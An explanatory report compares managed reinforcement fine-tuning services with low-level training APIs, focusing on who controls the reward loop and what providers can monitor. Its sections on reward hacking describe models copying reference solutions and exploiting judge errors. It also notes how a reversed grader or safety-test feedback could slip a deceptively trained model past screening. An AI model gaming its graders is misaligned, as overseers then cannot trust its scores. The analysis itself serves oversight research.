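# Managed reinforcement fine-tuning services and low-level training APIs: who controls the reward loop and what the provider can monitor

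## How rewards train a language model, and what a hosting company can decide

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task by scoring its answers and changing the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate example answers written in advance. Scoring suits tasks where a good answer is easier to recognize than to write. For example, a developer can check a program with a test suite, or a calculation against a known result.

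Few organizations own the hardware to train large models, so companies that host models sell training as a service. In managed reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader (a rule, program or model that turns an answer into a numeric reward), and the provider runs a training algorithm it has chosen. OpenAI built such a service, which it is now winding down, and Amazon sells another. A training-primitive API, like Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, is a hosted interface that instead offers single operations, such as generating text or computing a weight update, which the customer's own code combines into a training run. The choice between the two designs determines who controls the training and affects how much of it the provider can inspect and at which points it could step in.

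### One turn of the reward loop

Both designs run the same basic cycle, the reward loop. In each turn, the model generates several answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers differ because the model picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities. The grader gives each answer a numerical score. The training code subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get the answer's advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numeric parameters that determine its output, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The next turn starts from the changed model.

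Screening only the uploaded prompts can miss what a reinforcement fine-tuning run is meant to teach the model. The customer's file contains mostly questions, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it contains all the text the model will learn to produce. The model generates the answers during the run, and the grader determines which of them the model learns from.

The rule behind the weight update is the policy gradient ("policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model that chooses what to do). In its simplest form:

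gradient of expected reward = average over sampled answers of [ advantage × ∇ log π(answer | prompt) ]

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer, and ∇ gives the direction of weight change that increases the quantity after it fastest. For each sampled answer, the code finds the direction that would make that answer more likely and moves the weights that way in proportion to the advantage. If the advantage is negative, it moves them the opposite way, which makes the answer less likely. Lambert points out in *Post-Training Recipe Evolution and Advice* that supervised fine-tuning can't push down bad answers like this, because it only imitates good examples.

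The reward enters the formula only as a number, so the update works equally well whether that number comes from a public test suite or from a private program whose purpose only the customer knows.

### Where the baseline comes from

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing which model would be best, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain. The question is how to get one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long a standard algorithm for this work, trains a second neural network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It needs no second network, because it compares several answers to the same prompt with one another:

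advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 answers to each question. They kept PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update.

Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a tutorial for Tinker users, recommends subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Following Liu and colleagues (2025), it argues that the division gives too much influence to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. This choice changes which prompts shape the model most, and on a managed service the provider has already made it.

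With either version, a group in which every answer earns the same reward teaches the model nothing, because all the advantages are zero. The prompts therefore need to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. AWS's guide to its managed service, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, recommends supervised fine-tuning first if rewards stay at zero, and suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they already exceed 95 percent.

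### The KL penalty

So far nothing keeps the model from changing in ways that the grader does not measure. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The training code keeps a reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it was before fine-tuning, and charges the trained model for moving away from it:

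adjusted reward = reward − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

If both models give an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the reward doesn't change. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the larger the deduction. If training has made an answer less likely, the term adds a small bonus instead, but the average deduction over the trained model's own answers is never negative.

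The coefficient β sets the price. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on this family of methods, derives the model that training with the penalty would reach if it ran to perfection:

best probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

With a large β, the last factor is close to 1 for every answer, and the model barely changes from the reference model. With a small β, the factor grows steeply with the reward, and the model shifts its probability toward the highest-scoring answers. An answer that the reference model would never give stays at probability zero for any positive β.

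An early use of the penalty on language models, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), was meant to keep the output varied, coherent and on topic. It was also meant to keep the model from producing text for which the reward was unreliable, because the reward came from a second model that imitated human judgments and could be wrong about unfamiliar text.

It is still unclear how much restraint is useful. Shah and colleagues trained two models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, and lower values gave better scores. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, compared no penalty with a β that started at 0.005 and fell to zero. Without the penalty, the variety of the smaller model's output collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. Final accuracy was about 2 percent better with the penalty.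 The two findings are compatible, since the largest β in the second experiment was a tenth of the smallest in the first. Shah and colleagues also found that a β of 0.005 steadied asynchronous training, in which the answers come from a slightly outdated copy of the model.

They also found that the effect of β depends on how the penalty is implemented. A programmer can subtract the penalty from the reward or include it in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and can estimate it from samples with different formulas. With one common estimator, training was stable when the penalty was in the loss but collapsed, partly or completely, at every β they tried when it was in the reward. If a provider disclosed only its β, customers still would not know how strongly the penalty restrains their models.

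Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert cites GLM-5, a Chinese model whose developers removed it to speed up improvement. Lambert also reports a similar trade-off from a project to train agents that work in a computer terminal, where a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe had β = 0. One reason for the shift is that developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to exploit than a learned imitation of human judgment. Thinking Machines also sets β to zero by default, though its tutorial suggests 0.05 as a starting point. A customer who is free to choose β therefore has ordinary performance reasons to set it to zero.

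### LoRA

Updating every weight of a large model for every customer would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + γBA, where γ is a constant. Together, B and A form an adapter, whose width is called its rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that the method appeals to hosts because one server can hold a single copy of the original model and serve many adapters at the same time.

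In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics problems, LoRA learned as well by reinforcement as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The proposed explanation is that rewards carry little information. About 10,000 problems with 32 answers each yield some 320,000 bits if each score provides one bit, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has three million parameters. Thinking Machines sells only LoRA training, so it has an interest in this result. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so models that score equally on the task are not necessarily equivalent.

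### Reward hacking

Training pushes the model towards whatever earns the reward, including behavior the reward's designer didn't intend. Reward hacking means scoring well on the grader without doing what the designer wanted it to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from specification gaming, a broader term for satisfying the literal wording of any objective but not its purpose. Reward hacking specifically exploits the scoring mechanism. In one early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), a project on coding and other agents, models found copies of the reference solution in the software environment. On one set of coding tasks, they retrieved the solution this way in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a positive reward.

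Some graders that are themselves language models will accept a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's errors a model trained with GRPO exploits first. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a given string by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation set in, the model first exploited the string with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the string in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where a fake answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so receives a large advantage. The researchers had planted the strings in the model beforehand, and without that step they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps, so the experiment is better evidence of which loophole a model exploits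 first than of how common exploitation is.

Still, the result matters for how customer and host divide the work, because the prediction requires both samples from the model and access to the judge. A provider that runs both can make the prediction before training starts. If the customer keeps the judge on a private computer, the provider has the samples but lacks the access to the judge that it needs.

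### Who makes which decision

A training run involves at least nine decisions. The table shows who typically makes each one under the two designs. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model during or after training, and "open weights" are model parameters that anyone may download and run.

| Decision | Managed reinforcement fine-tuning | Training-primitive API |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Customer picks from the provider's list, often a short one | Customer picks from the provider's list, usually of open-weight models |
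| Prompts | Customer | Customer |
| Grader | Customer, in a form the provider supports | Customer, with any code |
| Algorithm and loss | Provider | Customer |
| KL coefficient β | Usually the provider | Customer |
| Learning rate and batch size | Customer, within the provider's limits | Customer |
| Stopping point | Customer may stop early or choose a checkpoint | Customer |
| Who holds the trained weights | Provider | Provider during training; customer may download them |
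| Who may run the result | Customer, on the provider's platform | Customer, anywhere after a download |

The learning rate sets the size of each weight change, and the batch size sets how much data is used to compute it. Along with the stopping point, they affect training efficiency and also determine how far a model can move from its starting point. A customer on a managed service who cannot change β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, can still move the model further by raising the learning rate or training for longer.

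The last two rows concern what happens after training. While the trained weights stay on the provider's machines, the provider can test a checkpoint before releasing it, watch how the customer uses it and withdraw it later. The provider can do none of these things with a copy the customer has downloaded.

Actual services don't fit neatly into the two columns. AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* lists eight settings for Amazon's managed service, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of answers per prompt (between 2 and 16), but not the algorithm or a KL coefficient. Predibase, another host, fixes GRPO as the algorithm for its reinforcement jobs but lets the customer choose the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule, the type of adapter and whether to stop early. Predibase's customers therefore have considerably more control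 than Amazon's, but they still don't control the loop itself.

At the other end, Baseten's Loops offers much the same low-level commands as Tinker: compute gradients, update the weights, sample from the model and download a checkpoint. It also has an optional helper function that attaches the reference model's probabilities, for customers who want a KL penalty. The host still makes some decisions. Thinking Machines promises Tinker's users full control over the training loop, but it chooses which base models to offer and trains them only with LoRA.

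## OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service and its wind-down

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service ran the whole reward loop, including the customer's grader, on OpenAI's machines. The only model it trained was o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering). OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for October 23, 2026, and the evidence indicates that the shutdown went ahead. That left the service with no model to train, although some existing customers can start other kinds of fine-tuning jobs until January 2027.

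### From prompt file to job request

OpenAI's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, includes a worked example that trains o4-mini to answer questions about the security practices of a fictional company, Copernicus. For each question, the model should return a short explanation and a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") showing whether Copernicus's security policy covers the point.

A customer began by uploading a training file and a validation file. Each line held a prompt and the reference values the grader needed. One example line contains the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?", the label "yes" and a sample explanation. The model received only the question, and the reference values went to the grader.

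The example puts the Copernicus policy in the instructions to a judge, a second model that scores the explanations. The policy appears in none of the prompts given to the model being trained, so that model has to learn what the policy contains from which of its answers get high scores.

A training file could hold up to 50,000 examples and a validation file up to 1,000, but OpenAI advised customers to start with between several dozen and a few hundred. It also advised them to choose tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer. The answers should also be hard to guess, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning and reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. The guide's sample data, which OpenAI presents only as an illustration, does not meet this standard. Four of its six lines are labeled "yes" and two "needs review", so a model that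 always answered "yes" would get two thirds of the labels right.

The customer then submitted a job request naming the two files, the base model, the grader and any optional settings. For answers in a fixed format, like the label and explanation in the example, the request also included a schema, a formal description of the fields. OpenAI's platform then ran the reward loop until it reached the end of the training data or the customer stopped the job.

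### The graders

Customers could choose from four basic kinds of grader and combine them with a formula. The table summarizes the options described on OpenAI's *Graders* reference page.

| Grader | How it scores an answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer equals, differs from or contains a reference text | Compares only the literal text |
| Text similarity | Closeness to a reference text, by fuzzy matching or by standard measures of shared word sequences | Needs a reference answer |
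| Model judge | Another model scores the answer according to the customer's instructions | Nine OpenAI models to choose from |
| Python | A function written by the customer returns a number | 256 kB of code, two minutes, 2 GB of memory, no network access |
| Combination | A formula over the scores of other graders | Can't contain another combination |

In the Copernicus example, a string check compares the label with the reference, a judge scores the explanation, and each contributes half of the reward:

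reward = 0.5 × label score + 0.5 × explanation score

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores each explanation on a five-level scale, from 0 if it is wrong or invents details to 1 if it agrees fully with the policy. A correct but incomplete explanation might earn 0.75.

Python graders gave customers the most freedom, since they could run any function that returned a number. However, the function had to work offline, with a fixed set of libraries that included the chemistry toolkit RDKit. It could not fetch a score from an outside server, so OpenAI held the complete scoring rule for every job. OpenAI also ran the judges and received their instructions with the job request. It therefore had what it needed to predict, as Lyu and colleagues did, which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first, but its guide to the service doesn't mention such a test.

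If the Python function crashed or returned something other than a valid number, the answer scored 0. A bug could therefore train the model away from correct answers, for example if correct answers in an unusual format crashed the grader while ordinary wrong answers earned partial credit. OpenAI published error counts for each grader, which could help customers notice such a problem.

### What a grader could read

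A grader had access to the fields in the customer's own data line and to the output that the model had just produced. OpenAI lists five output fields:

- the answer as text
- the answer as structured data, if the job had a schema
- the model's calls to external tools
- audio output
- "choices", which has the same structure as a reply from OpenAI's Chat Completions interface

There is no field for the model's hidden reasoning, and ordinary Chat Completions replies from OpenAI's reasoning models don't include it either, so customers could not reward or penalize the reasoning directly.

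The reasoning could make up nearly all of the model's output. In a sample training log in OpenAI's guide, the model averaged 3,376 tokens per answer, of which 3,330 were reasoning. The grader had to base its score on the remaining 46 or so.

Training still changed the reasoning. OpenAI describes the method as reinforcing the chain of thought behind higher-scoring answers, so reasoning that tends to precede a good score becomes more common, whatever it contains. Customers who wanted more careful reasoning could only reward better final answers. Asking for a written explanation, as in the Copernicus example, gives the grader more text to score, but that explanation is part of the answer and may not match the reasoning behind it. The output fields also left out the length of the reasoning, although customers could follow the average length on the job's dashboard.

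This restriction may have helped oversight because a customer's grader could not directly train the model to keep certain words or plans out of its reasoning. The reasoning may therefore have remained more informative for anyone allowed to read it. OpenAI generated that text on its own machines and could have inspected it, but its public description of the safety checks does not mention doing so.

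### Seven settings, and no KL coefficient

A customer could adjust seven hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a reference page for programmers, still listed them in October 2026. Microsoft sold a version of the service on its Azure cloud, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* gives the permitted values for four of the seven.

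| Setting | What it controls | Values on Azure, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | How many examples contribute to each weight update | — |
| Learning-rate multiplier | Size of each weight change, relative to a default | — |
| Epochs | Number of passes through the training file | — |
| Compute multiplier | How much the platform samples for each prompt | 0.5 to 3 |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers | Low, medium (default) or high |
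| Evaluation interval | Training steps between validation runs | 1 to 25 (default 1) |
| Evaluation samples | Answers to each validation prompt | 1 to 10 (default 5) |

The two evaluation settings affect only how the platform measures the model, while the other five affect what it learns. The compute multiplier was the closest a customer could get to choosing how many answers the algorithm compared for each prompt. Microsoft warns that the model may learn too little from the data if the value is low, and may overfit if it is high, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

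Customers could not choose the algorithm or set a KL coefficient. OpenAI calls the weight changes policy-gradient updates, a description that fits PPO, GRPO and many other algorithms. OpenAI does not say in its guide whether training included a KL penalty. If it did, OpenAI set the strength, and customers could not tell how strongly the penalty kept their model close to the original.

The same interface does offer such a coefficient for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, without sampling new answers during the run. Its "beta" setting plays the role of β in the KL penalty, because DPO is derived from the same formula for the best model under a penalty. OpenAI therefore let customers set the strength of the penalty when they supplied both answers, but kept that decision for itself when the model generated its own. OpenAI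 has not explained the difference. One possible reason is simplicity, since a poor choice of β can ruin a reinforcement run.

### Training and checkpoints

During a run, OpenAI reported the average reward on the current training batch and, at an interval the customer chose, the average reward on the validation file. The validation average is easier to compare over time because the prompts stay the same. The guide's sample log covers step 10 of a 20-step job, which took about 12 minutes and had a training average of 0.42 and a validation average of 0.68. Dividing the log's token totals by its average tokens per answer gives 501 graded training answers in that step but only 20 validation answers.

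The platform saved a checkpoint at each validation run and kept the three with the highest average validation reward. Each average covered only 20 answers, so chance can affect which three are kept. Any fault in the grader also affects the ranking. If the model has learned to exploit the grader, the checkpoints that exploit it best will tend to rank highest, and the platform may discard an earlier one saved before the exploit appeared. A customer who suspected a problem in time could pause the job, which saved the model's current state, and test that snapshot before deciding whether to resume.

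Once the job had finished, the customer could call the new model by its ID through the same interfaces as OpenAI's standard models.

### Safety checks

OpenAI first screened the customer's two data files automatically, and both had to pass. The screening started when the customer launched a job rather than at upload. A customer could reuse a file that had passed without waiting for another screening. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it screens for.

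The same training file can serve opposite purposes, depending on the grader. In the Copernicus example, changing the string check from "equals" to "does not equal" would reward wrong labels without any change to the file. OpenAI also had the grader and could have checked it together with the file, but the guide describes screening only of data and models.

After training, OpenAI tested the finished model in 13 categories of harmful output:

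- hate, hate combined with threats, and threatening harassment
- instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- violence
- advice on illicit acts
- propaganda
- advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data

If the test answers that failed in any category exceeded its threshold, OpenAI blocked the model from deployment and told the customer which categories had failed. This feedback helps a well-meaning customer correct the training data, but it would also show a malicious one which kind of output to tone down before the next attempt. OpenAI did not charge for the time the tests took.

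OpenAI's guide does not include the thresholds or test prompts, so outsiders can't tell how far a model could deteriorate before the company blocked it. The categories concern harmful content, and none covers deception or sabotage. None names biological weapons or hacking, although the illicit-acts category could include instructions for both. A Copernicus model trained with the reversed grader would give false answers about a company's security. Those answers would contain no hate, violence or instructions for crime, so the model could plausibly pass all 13 tests.

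OpenAI ran the same kind of screening on snapshots from paused jobs before customers could use them. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the final tests by pausing a job just before it finished. The guide does not specify whether the three automatically saved checkpoints received the same tests.

### Reward hacking as the customer's problem

None of the 13 categories covers reward hacking. In the guide, OpenAI warns that a model may have learned to earn high scores without being correct, and asks customers to inspect its behavior on representative prompts before deploying it. For jobs that use a model judge, OpenAI suggests on its graders page that customers also have human experts score the answers. If the judge's scores are high but the experts' are low, the model has probably hacked the judge. Experts' time is expensive in fields like medicine and law, two of the uses OpenAI recommended.

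Giving customers this task makes sense because they know best what the grader was meant to measure. But OpenAI could see the answers, scores and graders from many customers' jobs, so it could better recognize exploits that recur across jobs. OpenAI wrote that it intended to make grader hacking easier to detect during training.

Customers have instead lost the main tool for this purpose, OpenAI's Evals product. It recorded the prompts, answers and grader results from every validation run, so customers could compare the model's behavior at different stages of training. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's retirement schedule, existing evaluations were to become read-only on October 31, 2026, and Evals was to shut down on November 30. OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, a separate evaluation tool, as the replacement.

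### The wind-down

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never used fine-tuning. On July 2, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. These dates apply to every training method on the platform, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

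OpenAI explained the wind-down in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors, and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than training. As a result, it wrote, "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." It also said that it would add no models or features during the wind-down.

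This explanation fits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, customers often used example answers to teach a model a tone or an output format, which a more capable model can usually pick up from a prompt. OpenAI recommended the reinforcement service for complex tasks in specialized fields, such as diagnosis from a patient's history. A better general model may reduce the need for this training too, but the quoted part of the email doesn't cover this.

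Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, gave a different account of demand. Sawers reports Voss's argument that a small group of companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, which make coding tools, are training models more than ever. They run continuous reinforcement learning with their own specialists and hardware, while most other developers work on prompts, tools and tests around an unchanged model. If Voss is right, the companies that most want reinforcement learning also want more control than OpenAI's service gave them. Arize benefits from this shift, as does Tessl, the vendor that published Sawers's article.

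Developers complained mainly about lost investment. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing time spent on them had been wasted, since they would stop working when the base model did. The customer added that the choice of models had already been narrow, with only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised training and only o4-mini for reinforcement. Another participant guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. In a second thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer thought the decision might save money but felt that it weakened the main appeal of OpenAI's services. We can't tell from a few forum posts how common these views are, but the complaint about lost investment follows directly from the managed design, because customers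 had no copy of their trained models to move elsewhere.

### Whether any model remains to train

Reinforcement fine-tuning ended before the January deadline. On April 22, 2026, about two weeks before it announced the wind-down, OpenAI gave notice that o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions would shut down on October 23. One forum participant later called the notice the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed.

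OpenAI's wording made the consequences hard to follow. It promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it "deprecated" the base model, but by its own definition at the time, deprecation began with the announcement, months before the shutdown. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that the promise was wrong if taken literally, because fine-tuned versions of models that OpenAI had deprecated in April were still running in October. Access to fine-tuned models depended on the shutdown date instead. The same OpenAI page still carried a sentence from 2023 assuring customers that retiring certain older base models would not affect fine-tuned versions.

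The October shutdown appears to have happened on schedule. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article in the Brazilian magazine BIT, that OpenAI had switched off a group of older models, and named several from the October shutdown list, though not o4-mini. In November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which covers models that still run but have a retirement date. Its absence is good evidence that it has been shut down. Since o4-mini was the only model that the reinforcement service could train, and OpenAI had ruled out adding others, customers have almost certainly been unable to start a useful reinforcement job since October 23. The announcements concern the self-serve platform, so it is unclear whether OpenAI trains models for selected customers under private contracts.

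Supervised fine-tuning will last only slightly longer. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on January 14, 2027, along with all models fine-tuned from them. A customer who finishes training a GPT-4.1 model on January 6 can use it for only eight days, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity, which it says is possible in some cases. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave only three months' notice of this date, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models. It adds that customers cannot repeat their training on another OpenAI model. All nine models that could serve as judges in reinforcement jobs will also have reached their shutdown dates by January 14.

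### Microsoft's Azure version

Microsoft's preview also trained only o4-mini, screened training data in the same way and gave the same warning about reward hacking. Its graders were more limited than OpenAI's. As of July 2025, Microsoft offered no Python grader, accepted only two models as judges and did not allow a judge to be combined with other graders. A customer could not have run OpenAI's Copernicus example unchanged, because its grader combines a judge with a string check.

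Microsoft also limited accidental spending. A job could take up to 24 hours, and the platform paused it automatically once training and grading had cost $5,000. The customer could then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job with no further limit. The pause protected the customer's budget, but it also shows that a provider running the loop can stop a job partway through under its own rules. A provider could similarly pause a job that shows signs of reward hacking or fails a safety test.

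Azure's current offer is less clear than OpenAI's because it is uncertain whether Microsoft still accepts new reinforcement fine-tuning jobs, and for which models. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to its own API, and Microsoft sets separate dates for Azure. *model retirements*, an unofficial copy of Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, indicates that fine-tuned models on Azure follow a different retirement schedule from their base models, so a customer's fine-tuned o4-mini could still be running there after OpenAI has shut down its version.

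## Amazon's services: the customer's reward code inside Amazon's training run

In Amazon's managed service, Amazon runs the model and the training algorithm, while the customer's grader usually runs as separate code in the customer's Amazon account. The training service sends the model's answers to that code, which returns scores. OpenAI, by contrast, received the full definition of each grader in the job request.

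Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, announced the service in December 2025 as part of Bedrock, its platform for hosted AI models. At first, customers could train only Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning*, 2025). In February 2026, AWS added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and an interface that works with OpenAI's programming tools (AWS News Feed, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*).

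The shared interface should make it easier for customers of the service OpenAI is closing to switch to Amazon's. AWS's sample data contains the question "Do you have a dedicated security team?" from OpenAI's Copernicus example. Customers who switch would still have to rebuild their graders and start from a different model.

### One training step

The customer's grader is a function in AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* gives the format of the messages that pass between Bedrock and the function. One training step goes as follows:

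| Part of the step | Who executes it |
|---|---|
| Take a batch of prompts from the customer's data | Bedrock |
| Generate several answers to each prompt | Bedrock |
| Send each answer to the grader with its prompt, an ID and metadata, such as a reference answer | Bedrock |
| Score the answer | Customer's function |
| Return one overall score, with any component scores | Customer's function |
| Compute the advantages by GRPO and update the weights | Bedrock |

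In AWS's sample reply, the function returns an overall score of 0.85 and component scores of 0.9 for "accuracy" and 0.8 for "policy_compliance". The overall score here is the average of the two components, but the customer chooses how to combine them in code. The customer also names the components, so one called "accuracy" could measure something else.

A Lambda function can run for up to 15 minutes and call outside services, whereas OpenAI's Python graders had two minutes and no network access. AWS still recommends functions that finish within seconds and make few outside calls.

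Customers training a Nova model can instead choose a judge from the models on Bedrock and write instructions for it. Bedrock then converts the judge's settings into a Lambda function. Customers training an open-weight model don't have this option, but as AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains, their own function can call a judge.

The prompts can come from an uploaded file or from stored invocation logs, which record a customer's earlier requests to models on Bedrock. A company can therefore train a model on questions its own users have asked.

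### Eight settings, and no KL coefficient

AWS lists eight hyperparameters for Bedrock jobs, all of them optional:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 16 to 512 |
| Epochs | 1 to 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000001 to 0.001 |
| Answers per prompt | 2 to 16 |
| Reasoning effort | Low, medium or high |
| Maximum prompt length | No range given |
| Maximum answer length | No range given |
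| Steps between evaluations | 1 to 100 |

Bedrock customers cannot set a KL coefficient or choose an algorithm other than GRPO, but the highest learning rate they can choose is 10,000 times the lowest.

It is unclear whether Bedrock applies a KL penalty of its own. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*, which covers a different platform, describes reinforcement fine-tuning as including a "stay-close-to-baseline constraint" that prevents drift and exploitative behavior. This constraint could be a KL penalty, but AWS's sample settings for training Nova on SageMaker set the KL coefficient to zero, so the description is weak evidence that any particular job has such a penalty.

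### The 66 percent claim

AWS advertised the Bedrock service with "66% accuracy gains on average over base models". It did not publish the benchmark, the number of tasks or the results for individual tasks, or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain is more plausible, because an average gain of 66 points is possible only if the base models averaged 34 percent accuracy or less.

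The wording has since become weaker. AWS's user guide gives the figure as "up to 66% on average", which is hard to interpret because an average is a single number. In an April 2026 post, which the Hong Kong continuing-education school HKU SPACE republished as *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS promised "up to 66%". If the last version is correct, 66% is the best result and the average is lower.

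AWS has published one more specific example, which trains a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The reward rose from 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 during training, an increase of 29 to 41 points, or 52 to 73 percent in relative terms. A gain of about 66 percent is therefore possible on an easily checked task. But the example is weak evidence about the average gain, and reward during training is not the same as accuracy on new problems.

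### More control in SageMaker

SageMaker is AWS's platform for building and training machine-learning models. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* ranks three ways to train a Nova model. Bedrock is the simplest and least flexible. SageMaker training jobs offer more settings, and SageMaker HyperPod, where customers manage their own cluster of machines, offers the most.

For training jobs, the customer edits a recipe, a text file of settings. The current recipe for Nova 2 Lite, in AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, includes a KL coefficient, which the sample sets to 0.0. It also lets the customer change the clipping limit, add a bonus for varied output and choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The customer's Lambda function still scores the answers. The recipe doesn't offer a choice of algorithm, and it covers only single answers, so customers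 can't use it to train an agent over several turns.

It is unclear whether the KL coefficient would keep the model near its original state, because AWS describes `refit_freq`, set to 4 in the sample, as the "frequency of reference model updates". If training periodically replaces the reference model with a newer copy, a KL penalty would only slow the model's drift. AWS may instead mean the copy of the model that generates the answers, which any such system has to refresh, but the recipe doesn't specify which.

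The same recipe has an optional feature that lets Amazon's software help choose which prompts to train on. The model predicts how often it would solve each candidate prompt, and the trainer keeps those closest to a 50 percent success rate. By default, it considers eight times as many prompts as it needs. This avoids wasting computing time on prompts from which the model would learn nothing, but the customer can't tell from their file which prompts shaped the model most.

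SageMaker also has a serverless version, in which AWS chooses and manages the machines. AWS's *RFT* lists a switch for the KL penalty and a coefficient between 0 and 0.1 among its settings. The customer can turn the penalty off, so AWS can't rely on it to limit drift from the reference model. Even the maximum penalty is fairly weak. If training reached its theoretical optimum, each answer's probability would grow with exp(reward / β), where β is the coefficient. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 would become about 22,000 times as likely, relative to one that scores 0, as it was in the reference model. This number is only a rough guide, because actual training stops well before the optimum and GRPO rescales the rewards.

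An older recipe for the first generation of Nova models divided control in nearly the opposite way from Bedrock. AWS's *Proximal policy optimization (PPO)* describes 'reward models supplied by Amazon and examples that customers labeled with one of six categories, such as math or coding. Customers could set one KL coefficient in the loss and another in the reward. AWS told them that a higher coefficient preserves the model's general abilities, while a lower one improves performance on the target task but weakens those abilities. The full sample recipe set both coefficients to zero.

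### Agents and outside environments

In June 2026, AWS launched multi-turn reinforcement learning on SageMaker, which trains a model on whole tasks rather than single answers. A customer service agent might ask a question, look up an account, try a fix and check whether it worked, then receive a reward for the outcome. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization* (2026), the customer's agent can run on any infrastructure, while SageMaker manages the training loop and collects a record of each attempt. Customers can train Nova Lite 2.0 and three open-weight models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

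Multi-turn training gives customers more choice of algorithm than the other versions with public settings. AWS's *Hyperparameters reference* lists three loss functions and nine ways to compute the advantage. AWS's list of all configurable settings doesn't include a KL coefficient, so customers who move from a Nova training job to multi-turn training lose the explicit setting for drift.

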